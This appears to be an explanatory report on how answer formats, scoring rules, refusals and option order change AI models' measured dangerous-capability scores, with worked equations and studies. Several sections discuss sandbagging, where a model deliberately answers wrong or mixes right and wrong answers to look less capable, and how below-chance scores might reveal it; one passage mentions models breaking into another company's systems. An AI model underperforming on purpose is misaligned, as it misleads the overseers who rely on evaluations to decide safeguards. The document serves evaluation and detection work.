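# How answer format changes the measured dangerous capabilities of AI models

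## Dangerous-capability tests and their answer formats

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that would help cause severe harm. Most of these tests concern biological, chemical or cyber attacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the policy that links the company's safeguards to what its models can do, defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, distinguishes alignment tests, which look at whether a system does what its developers and users want, from dangerous-capability tests, which look at what it enables a particular actor to accomplish. A model that obeys its user can still be dangerous if that user wants to make a weapon.

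Developers run many of these tests themselves, usually before release. They also bring in outside testers such as SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that had access to two unreleased versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 for a week in April 2026. Governments also test models. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK's AI Security Institute draws on two years of testing more than 30 systems. The institute's American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of unreleased models, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

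### From a score to a decision

A frontier safety framework is a developer's published policy that ties safeguards to its models' capabilities. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards. OpenAI has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a model that reaches High needs safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches Critical also needs them during development.

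Thresholds describe what a model can do in the real world. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), one way a model can reach Critical in cybersecurity is by finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. That description includes no percentage, so someone has to decide whether a model's test scores show that it has reached the threshold. This is mostly a matter of judgement, though developers occasionally attach a number to a single test. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety report on a model for biologists, proposes 50% correct as the level of concern on a task that involves identifying which proteins bind to a target.

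The argument is easiest to make from a low score, because a model that cannot answer questions that a competent laboratory worker can answer presumably cannot coach a beginner through the same work. Concluding from a low score that a model lacks a capability is an inability claim, and developers have relied on such claims when releasing models. When OpenAI released o1-preview in 2024, it had not finished its hands-on laboratory test and cited three multiple-choice tests as substitutes, according to *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, a post on the forum LessWrong (CBRN means chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). If OpenAI had found high risk, it would have had to add safeguards before the release.

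Test results can also lead a developer to pause work on a model if they no longer support the claim that it is below a capability threshold, even if they do not prove that it has crossed it. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model then in development. It paused internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements.

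### One question in six formats

Testers can ask a model about the same piece of knowledge in very different ways. A format artifact is a change in score caused by how they ask or score a question, when the model's capability hasn't changed.

**Single choice.** A baker stirs dried yeast into water at 80 °C, mixes the dough and leaves it in a warm kitchen for two hours. It does not rise. What went wrong? (A) The kitchen was too warm. (B) The water killed the yeast. (C) The dough needed more salt. (D) The dough stood for too long. The answer key lists B as correct. Random guessing gets a quarter of such questions right, so the chance level is 25%. The model also sees the right answer among the options before it replies, whereas a baker with a flat loaf has no such list.

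**Multiple response.** The model now sees a list of statements and must select every correct one and no wrong one:

1. Water at 80 °C kills yeast.
2. Yeast raises dough by giving off gas.
3. Two more hours of waiting would have fixed this dough.
4. Mixing in fresh yeast with lukewarm water could rescue it.
5. Extra sugar would revive the dead yeast.

The correct set is 1, 2 and 4. A model that picks only 1 and 2 gets nothing, although it has identified the fault. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model from the developer Reflection, writes the rule as a formula:

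Accuracy = (1/N) × Σ 1[Ŝᵢ = Sᵢ]

Here N is the number of questions, Sᵢ is the set of correct statements for question i, and Ŝᵢ is the set the model selected. The bracket equals 1 if the two sets are identical and 0 otherwise. Random guessing on each statement would match the key about once in 32 tries (3%) with five statements and once in 1,024 with ten. A score of 30% is therefore well above chance here, whereas on a four-option test it is barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

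**Short open answer.** The tester describes the flat dough and asks what the baker should change, without showing any options. The reference answer might be "use cooler water", and a grader then has to decide whether "let the kettle stand for a while first" counts as the same answer. A model can also hedge by listing six possible causes that include the right one, so testers sometimes ask for a single cause.

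For a **rubric-graded long answer**, the tester asks the model to write full instructions for a beginner whose bread keeps failing. A rubric lists what the text must contain (water cool enough for yeast to survive, a way to check that the yeast is alive) and must not contain (advice to add more salt). This format is closer to the help a real user would want, but grading it takes far more judgement.

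**Completion scored by probability.** A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The tester supplies the text "The dough did not rise because the water was too" and compares the probability of "hot" with that of "cold" or "salty". The prompt contains no list of options, and the model doesn't write a reply. If an ending has several tokens, its probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, which puts long endings at a disadvantage. Testers often correct for this by dividing the logarithm of the ending's probability by its length, and the correction can change which ending scores highest.

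**Agent task with tools.** The model gets a computer with the recipe, a temperature log and the faulty program that runs a bread machine, and must produce a working program. It writes a command, software runs the command and returns the output, and the model writes the next one. Here it has to notice the hot water by itself. Time and tools are also part of the format. In one set of biology tasks, Reflection allowed each attempt up to 800 messages and two and a half hours.

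### Turning replies into scores

The quickest way to score a single-choice question is to compare the probabilities of the option letters. The tester ends the prompt with "Answer:", checks how likely the model is to continue with A, B, C or D, and counts the most likely letter as its answer. A model that gives B 40% and A 35% scores the same as one that gives B 99%. The method always yields an answer, even if the model would have declined to give one when writing freely. It also leaves no room for reasoning before the letter. It requires access to the probabilities, which outsiders have only if the weights are public or the company's service reports them.

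Extracting a letter from written text works with any model that can reply. In the *WMDP* test from Inspect Evals, a public library of ready-to-run tests, the prompt tells the model to reply only with the word ANSWER, a colon and one letter. A program then searches the reply for that pattern and may miss a correct answer that is worded differently. Reflection's team had a small problem of this kind. Their prompt template had a dollar sign before the placeholder for the letters, some models copied the sign into their replies, and the parser treated clear answers as missing. The team fixed this by removing the sign before parsing.

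For open answers, testers commonly use another model as judge, giving it the question, the reply, and a reference answer or rubric that the tested model never sees. Reflection uses three judge models for one biology test and counts an answer as correct only if at least two accept it. UK AISI has a model judge score laboratory procedures from 1 to 10, where anything below 5 lacks at least one essential component. A judge's mistakes affect the score unless testers check its grades against real results, which UK AISI has done by trying selected procedures in a laboratory.

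Some tasks need none of these methods, because a program can directly test what the model produces. *LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026), a collection of biology research tasks, does this for DNA primers, the short strands that mark where a copying reaction should start. Its software simulates the reaction with the primers the model designed. Evaluators still have to choose how to score repeated attempts. If a model solves each of ten tasks on exactly one of three tries, its average success rate is 33%, but the share of tasks it solved at least once is 100%.

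### WMDP, LAB-Bench and the Virology Capabilities Test

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy benchmark, or WMDP, tests knowledge that lies close to hazardous knowledge in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemical security. Academics and technical consultants first worked out how an attacker might use a model, then wrote questions about precursors, neighbours and components of the hazardous knowledge (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024, *The WMDP Benchmark*). At least two experts from different organisations checked each question. The benchmark has 4,157 questions in the 2024 paper and 3,668 in the version Inspect Evals distributes. All have four options, but a model can answer some, called shortcut questions, from clues in the options without the knowledge they are meant to test.

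Li and colleagues chose multiple choice so that other researchers could score models automatically. They also intended the test to measure unlearning, which is training that tries to remove knowledge from a model. They argue that a model with a low score likely lacks the knowledge to help an attacker, but that a model with a high score is not necessarily unsafe, because it may be unable to combine the facts into a working plan. The conclusion about low scores holds only if nothing about the format or the testing lowered the score.

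LAB-Bench covers ordinary biology research, but developers use parts of it in dangerous-capability tests because a weapons maker would need many of the same laboratory skills. Inspect Evals' *LAB-Bench* lists 1,967 public multiple-choice questions in eight parts, from 33 long problems about cloning DNA to 600 questions on DNA and protein sequences. A model can skip a question by choosing "Insufficient information", so there are three scores. If a model skips 20 questions out of 100 and gets 60 right, its accuracy is 60%, its coverage (the share it attempted) is 80%, and its precision (the share of attempts it got right) is 75%.

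ProtocolQA is the part of LAB-Bench that matters most for weapons testing. Each of its 108 public multiple-choice questions describes a laboratory procedure with a planted error that makes the experiment fail, and the model must say how to fix it. OpenAI has rewritten all 108 as short open questions, which it considers harder and more realistic. Laurent and colleagues, who created LAB-Bench, call the original multiple-choice format a concession to easier grading, and their successor test, ProtocolQA2, has 125 tasks with open answers.

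SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures troubleshooting skill in a virology laboratory, including practical know-how learned at the bench and the ability to interpret images of experiments. It concentrates on methods that could serve both medicine and weapons, and leaves out overtly hazardous material. Its standard format is multiple response. The original had 322 questions. The July 2026 version has 279, each with four to ten statements. Of these questions, 172 need an image, leaving 107 for a text-only test. Two VCT scores are comparable only if they come from the same version and subset.

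### Refusals, elicitation and sandbagging

A model can know an answer and not give it, most plainly when it refuses because the request looks harmful. Suppose a model refuses 40 questions out of 100 and gets 45 of the other 60 right. It scores 45% if refusals count as wrong answers, as they do in Reflection's VCT scores, and 75% if the tester leaves them out. SecureBio's refusal-corrected figures leave them out, but such figures can be skewed because the questions a model refuses may be harder or easier than the ones it answers.

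A cleaner solution is to test a helpful-only model, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests. Outside testers often get something between a helpful-only model and the fully safeguarded version. Developers frequently give the American government's testers models with reduced or removed safeguards. In SecureBio's tests of GPT-5.5, the separate filters on biological content were off, but the model itself could still refuse.

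Elicitation means trying to get a model's best performance. Testers can improve the prompt, add tools such as web search, allow more computing time, or fine-tune the model, which means training it further on similar tasks. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's measured score and what it achieves with better elicitation. Nobody can measure the full gap, because there may always be a better method that no one has tried. UK AISI acknowledges that its results may generally underestimate what models can do.

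Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance on an evaluation. A refusal is visible in the transcript, but a sandbagging model can give a plausible wrong answer instead. On a multiple-choice test, that answer is a single wrong letter, which looks the same as a wrong letter from a model that doesn't know the answer.

### What a wrong score costs

If a score is too high, the model looks more dangerous than it is. The developer adds safeguards it doesn't need and delays a useful product, and scientists with legitimate questions run into refusals. The events of August 2026 give some idea of how burdensome precautions can be, though nothing suggests that OpenAI's test results were wrong. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes the company's response to the results on Astra and to an incident in which OpenAI models had broken into the systems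 of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned training run on hold. It estimated that the new monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing as the work it monitors.

If a score is too low, a developer releases a model without safeguards it needed. Most of the resulting harm falls on people who had no part in the decision, and at worst it is the severe harm that the thresholds exist to prevent. A company that runs the model on its own servers can add filters or withdraw it after release. But Reflection published Beam's weights, after rating the model "Limited" in biology, chemistry, cyber offence and loss of control, meaning that it added no material risk over comparable open models. If a rating like that turns out to be wrong, the developer cannot recall the copies that people have already downloaded.

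## What a test score can show in theory

A model's score on a multiple-choice test depends on more than what the model knows. Lucky guesses and clues in the options raise the score, while refusals and replies that the scoring program fails to read lower it. Testers can use a simple equation that includes all of these factors to estimate roughly how much a score can change when they change the format but not the model.

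### Building the score from its parts

Let k be the share of questions to which the model knows the answer, and m the number of options. If the model gets every known question right and guesses blindly on the rest, its expected score is

score = k + (1 − k)/m

*Effects of Test Length and Scoring Methods on Pass or Fail Classification* (Pink, Meisel and colleagues, 2026) used this equation with five options to simulate medical and dental exams. On a test with four options and 100 questions, a model with k = 40% answers 40 from knowledge and guesses right on a quarter of the other 60, which adds 15, so it scores 55%.

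Some questions give themselves away, for instance because the correct option is longer and more carefully worded than the others. Let s be the share of the unknown questions that the model can solve from such clues:

score = k + (1 − k) × [s + (1 − s)/m]

If s is one third, the model gets 20 of the 60 unknown questions right from the clues, and guessing on the remaining 40 adds another 10 correct answers. The score rises to 70% with no gain in knowledge.

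Refusals and extraction failures pull the other way. If the model refuses a share r of all questions, and the scoring program then fails to read a share e of its answers, the full equation is

score = (1 − r) × (1 − e) × {k + (1 − k) × [s + (1 − s)/m]}

If a model that would otherwise score 70% refuses 10% of the questions, and refusals are marked as wrong, its score drops to 63%. If the program also misses 5% of the remaining answers, the score drops to about 60%. Both figures assume that refusals fall evenly on questions the model would have got right and wrong, which they may not. Leaving missed answers aside, a model that refuses only questions it would have got right scores 60%, while one that refuses only questions on which it would have guessed blindly among four options scores 67.5%.

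The equation also leaves out partial knowledge, and Kanzow, Schmidt and Kanzow (2023), in *Scoring Single-Response Multiple-Choice Items*, think most human examinees have some. A model that can rule out two of the four options on every question it doesn't know gets half of those questions right, so it scores 70%, like the model with the clues. It gets the same score whether it ruled out those options because it knows something about yeast or because they were shorter, but the extra points reflect real, if incomplete, knowledge only in the first case.

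### Why guessing fails on multiple-response questions

A blind guesser needs only one lucky guess to answer a single-choice question, but must guess correctly on every statement of a multiple-response question. With t statements, the chance of doing so is (1/2)^t. On the Virology Capabilities Test, this chance ranges from 6% to 0.1%, depending on the number of statements.

Elimination doesn't help much on multiple-select questions either. *Use of Multiple-Select Multiple-Choice Items in a Dental Undergraduate Curriculum* points out that examinees must judge each statement separately, because whether one is correct doesn't depend on the others. On a single-choice question with four options, anyone who can reject three has found the answer. Testers can make multiple-select questions easier to guess by revealing how many statements are correct. If a guesser knows that exactly three of five statements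 are correct, only ten sets are possible, and the chance of guessing the right one rises from 3% to 10%.

Partial knowledge also earns little credit in this format. Suppose a model knows 40% of individual statements and guesses the rest with a 50% chance of being right, so that it judges 70% of statements correctly. If its mistakes are independent, it gets all five statements right on only 17% of five-statement questions (0.7 to the fifth power) and all ten right on 3% of ten-statement questions. Even a model that judges 90% of statements correctly would get all ten right on only 35% of questions. A model can therefore know a good deal about the subject and still score low on such a test.

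### One model and a 65% threshold

Suppose a developer sets 65% correct on a test as the level of concern. The table gives the expected score in several formats for the model with k = 40%. The multiple-response score applies if the model knows either all five statements in a question or none. The open-ended score applies if guessing never works and the grader makes no mistakes.

| Format | No refusals | 10% refused, marked wrong |
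|---|---|---|
| Open-ended | 40% | 36% |
| Multiple response, five statements | 42% | 38% |
| Four options, no clues | 55% | 50% |
| Four options, clues solve a third of unknown questions | 70% | 63% |

The model crosses the threshold in one case out of eight. A developer with that one result would start adding safeguards, and a developer with any of the others might release the model without them.

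These differences are much larger than the standard error that testers usually report. For a score S on n questions, that error is the square root of S(1 − S)/n. The biology part of WMDP has 1,273 questions, so the standard error is about 1.3 percentage points at the scores in the bottom row. The clues moved the score by 15 points, and the refusals moved it by 7.

Some benchmarks report an interval instead. *CogniLoad* (2025), a test of logical reasoning, uses the Wilson method, a standard way to calculate the range of true accuracies that fit a result. For a score of 63%, the method gives a 90% interval of about 61% to 65% with 1,273 questions, and about 55% to 70% with ProtocolQA's 108. More questions narrow the interval, but if the writers produce them in the same way, the clues remain, and a large test can give a very precise figure for the wrong quantity.

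Sampling error still matters close to a threshold. Pink and colleagues simulated an examinee with k = 45% taking an exam whose pass mark corresponds to k = 50%. The examinee should fail, but passed 24% of the time with 100 questions and 9% of the time with 300. Getting the decision right 95% of the time took 402 questions, even in simulations without clues or refusals.

### Correcting for guessing

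Examiners have tried to take guessing out of scores for a century. According to Kanzow and colleagues, Holzinger described the best-known correction in 1924: count the right answers and subtract the wrong ones divided by m − 1. With 55 right and 45 wrong on four-option questions, that is 55 − 15 = 40, the share the model really knows. *MuseBench* (2026), a benchmark on understanding art, uses an equivalent formula:

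corrected score = (score − 1/m)/(1 − 1/m)

It gives 0 for blind guessing, 1 for a perfect score, and a negative number for anything worse than guessing.

The correction is accurate only if guessing is the only source of error in the score. Kanzow and colleagues assume in their calculations that the options contain no clues. Our model used clues to score 70%, which the formula corrects to 60%, but the model knows only 40% of the answers.

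Testers can work backwards from a score to k only if they know the other terms in the full equation. Suppose a model scores 63% and there are no extraction failures. Without clues or refusals, k is 51%. If the model refused 10% of questions but had no clues, k is 60%. If clues gave away the answers to a third of the questions the model didn't know, and it refused none, k is 26%. Testers have to measure the other terms separately. They can count refusals in the transcripts and read the replies that the program rejected. To measure the effect of clues, they can run a choices-only test, in which the model sees the options but not the question.

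Pink and colleagues compared plain scoring, Holzinger's correction, and a harsher rule that subtracts a full point for each wrong answer. When everyone answered every question and the pass mark moved with the scoring rule, all three passed and failed the same people, because each score is a rescaling of the others. Keeping the same pass mark across rules leads to mistakes, because the same knowledge earns different scores. With five options, someone who knows half the material can expect 60% under plain scoring, 50% under the correction and 20% under the harsher rule. Across the 21 scoring rules that Kanzow and colleagues collected, that person's expected score ranges from −60% to 92%.

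If a model may decline to answer, a penalty for wrong answers can change more than the scale of the scores. *Check The Scoreboard* (2026) tested 31 language models with a penalty that makes a blind guess worth zero on average. The ranking stayed close to the ranking by plain accuracy. But GPT-5 models rarely declined, while some weaker models, such as Command-R+, often did, so the penalised score also depends on how willing a model is to guess.

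Testers can also ask each question several times. *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* (2025) calculates that a blind guesser with five options has about one chance in ten million of being right on all ten of ten attempts. This assumes the guesses are independent. A model that picks C whenever it is unsure will pick C every time, so testers would have to shuffle the options between attempts. Even then, any clue in the wording of an option would be present in every attempt.

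### The answer-key floor

The guessing term 1/m assumes that guesses are spread evenly over the letters or that the answer key is balanced. *Can We Make an LLM Dumber, or Is It Just Playing Dumb?* (Gan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) sets out a useful result about very low scores that comes from dropping this assumption.

Let p(c) be the share of questions whose correct letter is c, and q(c) the share of replies that choose c. If the model's choice of letter has nothing to do with the correct answer, the two are independent. The chance that the key has A and the model also picks A is then p(A) × q(A), and likewise for the other letters. Adding these up gives

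expected score = Σ p(c)q(c)

Since the shares q(c) add up to 1, this is a weighted average of the shares in the key, so it cannot be lower than the smallest of them. The smallest share of any letter in the key is therefore the lowest score such a model can expect, called the answer-key floor.

Suppose the correct letter is A for 20% of questions, B for 25%, C for 27% and D for 28%. A model that always answers A scores 20%, one that always answers D scores 28%, and one that spreads its answers evenly scores 25%. In the four-option test that Gan and colleagues used, D was the rarest correct letter, at 23.7%. If testers make each letter correct equally often or shuffle the options at random, a model that picks letters without regard to the question has an expected score of 25%, however strongly it prefers one letter.

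The derivation assumes that the model answers every question with a letter. If a model refuses 10% of questions and testers mark these as wrong, the floor with a balanced answer key falls from 25% to 22.5%. Replies that the program cannot read lower it in the same way. In an experiment with small language models, Cacioli (*Below-Chance Blindness*, 2026) treated refusals as missing, then repeated the analysis with refusals counted as wrong and got the same result.

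A guesser can also score somewhat below chance through bad luck. *Chance-level hit rates in closed-set, forced-choice audiometry*, a paper on hearing tests, uses the binomial distribution (the distribution of the number of successes in repeated independent trials) to find a lower limit for scores that guessing can explain. On 100 four-option questions with a balanced key, a guesser gets 14 or fewer right less than 1% of the time. On 1,273 such questions, the corresponding limit is about 22%. Adding options lowers the chance score, which leaves less room for scores below it. Cacioli's questions had ten options, so chance was 10%. With 500 questions per test and a strict standard to allow for twelve separate tests, a score had to fall to about 6% to count as below chance.

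A score significantly below the floor means that the model's choices are related to the answer key, but in the wrong direction, because a model that did not know the answers would have gotten more of them right. The obvious explanation is that the model recognized the correct answers and deliberately avoided them, and Gan and colleagues interpret such scores this way.

Such low scores can also have other causes. Consider a quiz on the capitals of Australia, Turkey, Canada and Brazil, with Sydney, Istanbul, Toronto and Rio de Janeiro among the options. Someone who assumes that a country's largest or most famous city is its capital would get every question wrong without knowing the capitals or trying to fail. A test full of tempting wrong options could produce the same result in an honest model, as could a faulty scoring program that records every A as B and every B as C. The paper on hearing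 tests lists technical and procedural errors, along with feigning, as possible causes of such scores.

Even if the model recognised the right answers and avoided them, its reasons remain unknown. It may have been following an instruction, since some models have scored below the floor when researchers asked them to do badly. Gan and colleagues state that a score below the floor is not proof of intent.

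A score above the floor is no evidence that a model answered honestly. A model that knows every answer on a four-option test can score about 25% by choosing letters at random, or 60% by deliberately answering 40 of every 100 questions wrong, and evaluators could not tell from either score alone that it had done so.

### Tests for feigned impairment

The reasoning about scores below chance comes from clinical psychology. By the mid-1970s, clinicians were examining people whose deafness they doubted with forced-choice tests, in which the patient must pick one of the given answers. *The Detection of Malingered Amnesia* describes a version for defendants who say they remember nothing of a crime. The examiner takes details from police reports and pairs each with a plausible false one. Someone with no memory of the events should get about half right, while someone who is hiding their memory of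 them often gets far fewer.

Tsuji (2023), in *Effectiveness of the forced‐choice coin test for detecting malingering*, describes a theft suspect who appeared to have an intellectual disability. The examiner repeatedly showed him two small sets of coins and asked which was worth more, and he chose the wrong set more than ten times in a row. Someone who couldn't tell which set was worth more would get ten out of ten wrong about once in a thousand attempts.

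Clinicians disagree about how strong the evidence has to be. Binder and Chafetz (2017), in *Determination of the smoking gun of intent*, argue for a significance level of 0.20 instead of the usual 0.05. On a test with 50 two-way choices, that raises the limit from 18 correct answers to 21, and up to one honest guesser in five will look like a faker. Testers who run many AI models through many tests would get many false alarms at that level. A 2026 review, *The Medicolegal Implications of Functional Neurological Disorder*, uses the more cautious phrase "possible evidence" of intentional exaggeration.

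Many people who fake an impairment never score below chance. Orthey, Vrij and colleagues (2019), in *Eliciting Response Bias Within Forced Choice Tests to Detect Random Responders*, report that forced-choice tests in earlier laboratory studies caught 40% to 60% of fakers and cleared about 95% of genuine performers. Most of the fakers who escaped had understood how the test works and mixed right and wrong answers. In their own experiment, all 73 students used this mixed strategy while pretending to be red-green colour-blind over 100 trials. In the standard version of the test, the students' total scores did not distinguish them from simulated guessers. The order of their answers helped somewhat, because people who try to look random switch between right and wrong too often. The experiment did not test whether AI models do the same.

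Clinicians also set cut-offs far above chance to catch more fakers. In the Test of Memory Malingering, described in *A Review of Approaches to Detecting Malingering in Forensic Contexts*, the patient sees 50 drawings and then picks each one out of a pair. Guessing gives a score of about 25, but 45 or less on the later trials raises suspicion. Scores between chance and the cut-off are ambiguous. *Effort, symptom validity testing, performance validity testing and traumatic brain injury* (Bigler, 2014) describes a man who scored 78% on a test with a cut-off of 85%. Scans showed damage to his frontal and parietal lobes, and his family reported that he had become apathetic, so he may have failed because of his injury rather than because he was faking.

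Setting cut-offs like these requires knowing how people with real impairments perform. The nearest equivalent for an AI model is a model known to be weaker, and Gan and colleagues use a smaller model from the same family. Cacioli adds that the human tests mostly have two answer options, that scores below chance are rare even among people who are faking, and that clinicians rely on several tests together.

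### From a low score to an inability claim

Showing that a model can do something is much easier than showing that it can't. If a model breaks into a test system, it has that ability, at least in those conditions. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, call such results lower bounds on a model's abilities. They argue that tests cannot supply upper bounds, since testers never know the full elicitation gap, the difference between what a model does in a test and what it could do. They cite a cybersecurity test in which GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of the software flaws of one type. With better supporting software, it exploited 71% on the first attempt.

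In multiple-choice tests, even a positive result shows less than most readers would assume. A model is unlikely to produce a working attack on a test system by luck, but the model in the worked example scored 70% while knowing 40% of the answers. Its score shows only that it can pick the right option on that test.

Barnett and Thiergart conclude that a failed test "does not on its own provide strong evidence" that a capability is missing. The evidence is stronger if the testers were likely to find the capability had it been there. Suppose they start with a 50% probability that a model has the capability, and a model without it always scores low. If their methods would reveal the capability 90% of the time, a low score cuts that probability to 9%. If the methods would work only half the time, it falls to 33%. A multiple-choice test that counts refusals as wrong, and whose results nobody has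 checked for sandbagging, may be closer to the second case.

Barnett and Thiergart acknowledge that, for misuse, what matters is whether attackers could draw out a capability, so developers also don't need to prove that no method ever could. Testers can have advantages that attackers lack, such as a helpful-only model or permission to fine-tune. Showing that attackers can't draw out a capability is therefore possible in principle, but only if the testers are better than the attackers at getting results out of the model and the questions test something an attacker really needs. Once the weights are public, testers lose most of their advantage, because attackers can fine-tune the same model and keep trying for years.

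## Experiments on option order and option labels

A model can change its answer to a question when testers change only the order of the options. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) describes a school science question that asks which type of energy a radiator gives off. The options were heat, light, solar and electrical, in that order, and Phi-3-mini, a small open model, correctly answered A. When the researchers moved heat to B, C and D in turn, the model still answered A, which then stood for electrical, solar and light respectively. The model had some knowledge of the answer, since it still gave heat between 32% and 44% of the probability in those three orders. A tester who used only one order would have counted the question as known with the original order and unknown with any of the others.

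### Letter preference and the PriDe correction

Two papers from 2024 started much of this research. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka found that reordering the options could change a model's accuracy substantially. They suspected that order matters most when a model gives its top options similar probabilities, and Ok and colleagues reported that GPT-4's answer probabilities supported this. Taking a majority vote over several orders improved accuracy.

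Zheng and colleagues found that the option letters cause much of models' sensitivity to option order. For example, a model may give extra probability to A whatever answer it stands for. Position also had an effect, which varied with the model and the task. Ordinary reordering cannot separate the two effects, because the first option is always labelled A.

Their correction, PriDe, treats the probability of each letter as the product of two numbers:

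P(letter) ∝ letter preference × support for the option behind that letter

Suppose a model is asked whether water at 80 °C kills yeast, with the options "yes" and "no". Its letter preference is 60% for A and 40% for B, and its support is 55% for "yes" and 45% for "no". With "yes" at A, the products of letter preference and support are 0.33 for A and 0.18 for B, so A has a probability of 65% and the model answers correctly. With "yes" at B, the products are 0.27 for A and 0.22 for B, so A has a probability of 55% and the model answers A again, which is now wrong.

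The tester sees only the final probabilities. PriDe recovers the letter preference from them in three steps:

1. Ask a small sample of the questions, such as 5%, in every rotation of the options. A rotation moves each option one place along and the last option to the front.
2. For each of these questions, take the geometric mean of each letter's probabilities over the rotations. In the yeast example, this is √(0.647 × 0.551) = 0.597 for A and √(0.353 × 0.449) = 0.398 for B. Rescaled to add up to 1, the two numbers are 60% and 40%, the letter preference that the example started with. The support for the options has cancelled out, because every option has stood behind every letter once.
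3. Average the preferences over the sample, and divide the letter probabilities on all other questions by the result. With "yes" at B, A's 55% becomes 0.55/0.60 = 0.92, and B's 45% becomes 0.45/0.40 = 1.12. The corrected answer is B, which is right.

PriDe takes little compute because the tester runs each question outside the sample in only one option order. But it works only if the tester can see the letter probabilities. It also corrects every question for the same average preference, so if the real preference varies between questions, the correction will be too strong for some and too weak for others.

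### Flip rates in four models

In *A, B, C, or Stable?*, Hanna and Feng (2026) measured how often answers change in two closed models and two small open ones. They asked 1,140 questions from MMLU, an exam covering 57 academic subjects, each with its options in every rotation. They report the flip rate, which is the share of questions on which the content of the model's chosen option changes between rotations. A model that always answers A therefore flips on every question, because the option labeled A is different in each rotation. They also report the recall standard deviation, which measures how much accuracy varies with the letter of the correct option, in percentage points.

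The table gives the results when the models replied with a letter at once and when the prompt told them to reason briefly first.

| Model | Accuracy | Flip rate | Recall standard deviation | Accuracy with reasoning | Flip rate with reasoning | Recall standard deviation with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 81.8% | 20.3% | 2.0 | 89.1% | 13.1% | 0.6 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.5% | 22.5% | 0.4 | 86.8% | 21.3% | 0.7 |
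| Qwen2.5-7B | 74.3% | 31.2% | 2.3 | 75.3% | 33.8% | 3.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 59.1% | 54.7% | 5.6 | 65.6% | 53.3% | 0.8 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer on more than a fifth of the questions, yet its accuracy was almost the same wherever the correct option was placed. This is possible because gains and losses cancel out. Suppose that in every rotation a model gets the same 40 of 100 questions right and the same 10 wrong. Its answers to the other 50 change with the order, and 25 of them are right in each rotation, though not always the same 25. The model then scores 65% in every rotation despite a flip rate of 50%.

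If someone chose the option order separately for each question, that model's score would fall to 40% with the worst orders and could rise to as much as 90% with the best. Published figures on reordering are therefore hard to compare unless it is clear whether the researchers applied one rule to the whole test or searched for the best and worst order of each question.

A score can shift by more than the recall standard deviation, because with four letters the gap between the best and worst letter is roughly two to three times that figure. If a tester moved every correct option from a model's worst letter to its best, Llama would gain roughly 11 to 16 points, GPT-4.1 mini 4 to 6, and Claude Haiku 4.5 about one.

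Real answer keys are much more even than that. Suppose a model gets 67% right when the correct letter is A, 60% for B, 57% for C and 52% for D, a spread about as uneven as Llama's. With a balanced key, it scores 59%. If A is correct on only 20% of questions, B on 25%, C on 27% and D on 28%, it scores 58.4%. A strong letter preference lowers this model's score by about half a point, because its gains on some questions nearly offset its losses on others.

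Testers can also mistake an effect of the questions for an effect of the option letters. In Hanna and Feng's MMLU sample, 41 questions had a correct answer such as "all of the above", and in 37 of them that answer was D. When the researchers showed GPT-4.1 mini one option at a time, without letters, its accuracy was 77.4% on questions whose correct answer had been D, compared with 84% to 87% for the other letters. Option position could not have caused this gap, because the model received each option separately. Without the "all of the above" questions, accuracy for D rose to 82.6%. Rotating the options avoids the problem because every question then counts toward the accuracy for every letter.

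### Reasoning before the answer

On MMLU, reasoning clearly reduced flips only for GPT-4.1 mini. The changes in the other three models' flip rates were small enough to be due to chance. With reasoning, Llama's accuracy became nearly even across the answer letters, although its answers changed about as often as before. On ARC-Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions, reasoning lowered GPT-4.1 mini's flip rate from 6.1% to 3.8% but raised Claude Haiku 4.5's from 8.4% to 11.0%.

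Some of these flips are unrelated to option order. Hanna and Feng asked 100 of the MMLU questions four times with the options in the same order and the sampling temperature at zero, a setting meant to make replies repeatable. GPT-4.1 mini changed its answer on 0 questions without reasoning and 4 with reasoning, Claude Haiku 4.5 on 3 and 12, Qwen on 1 and 21, and Llama on 10 and 27. Written reasoning is long, so it has many points at which a small difference can change the final answer.

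The flip rate is also based on four answers per question, so the two sets of figures are roughly comparable. Without reasoning, Llama changed its answer on 55% of questions when the order changed and on 10% when it stayed the same. With reasoning, the figures were 53% and 27%. Reasoning may have made Llama less sensitive to order but less consistent in general, and the flip rate alone would not show either change. The repeat runs covered only 100 questions, so this reading is tentative.

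Majority voting over the four rotations raised MMLU accuracy by 0.3 to 2.8 points without reasoning. With reasoning, it raised the accuracy of Claude, Qwen and Llama by 3 to 5 points over a single reply and left GPT-4.1 mini's almost unchanged. Voting over repeated replies in a single order would probably produce some of this gain too.

### Flip rate and positional skew

Researchers often summarise position bias by counting how unevenly a model's answers fall on the letters. Ok and colleagues show that one such measure, the standard deviation of the letters' shares of all answers, is a product of two quantities:

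unevenness of all answers = flip rate × positional skew

The positional skew is the standard deviation of the letters' shares among the answers to questions that flip. This is because the other questions cannot make the totals uneven. If the model picks the same option in every rotation, that option appears once at each letter, so the question adds one answer each to A, B, C and D. Any unevenness must come from the questions that flip, in proportion to how many there are.

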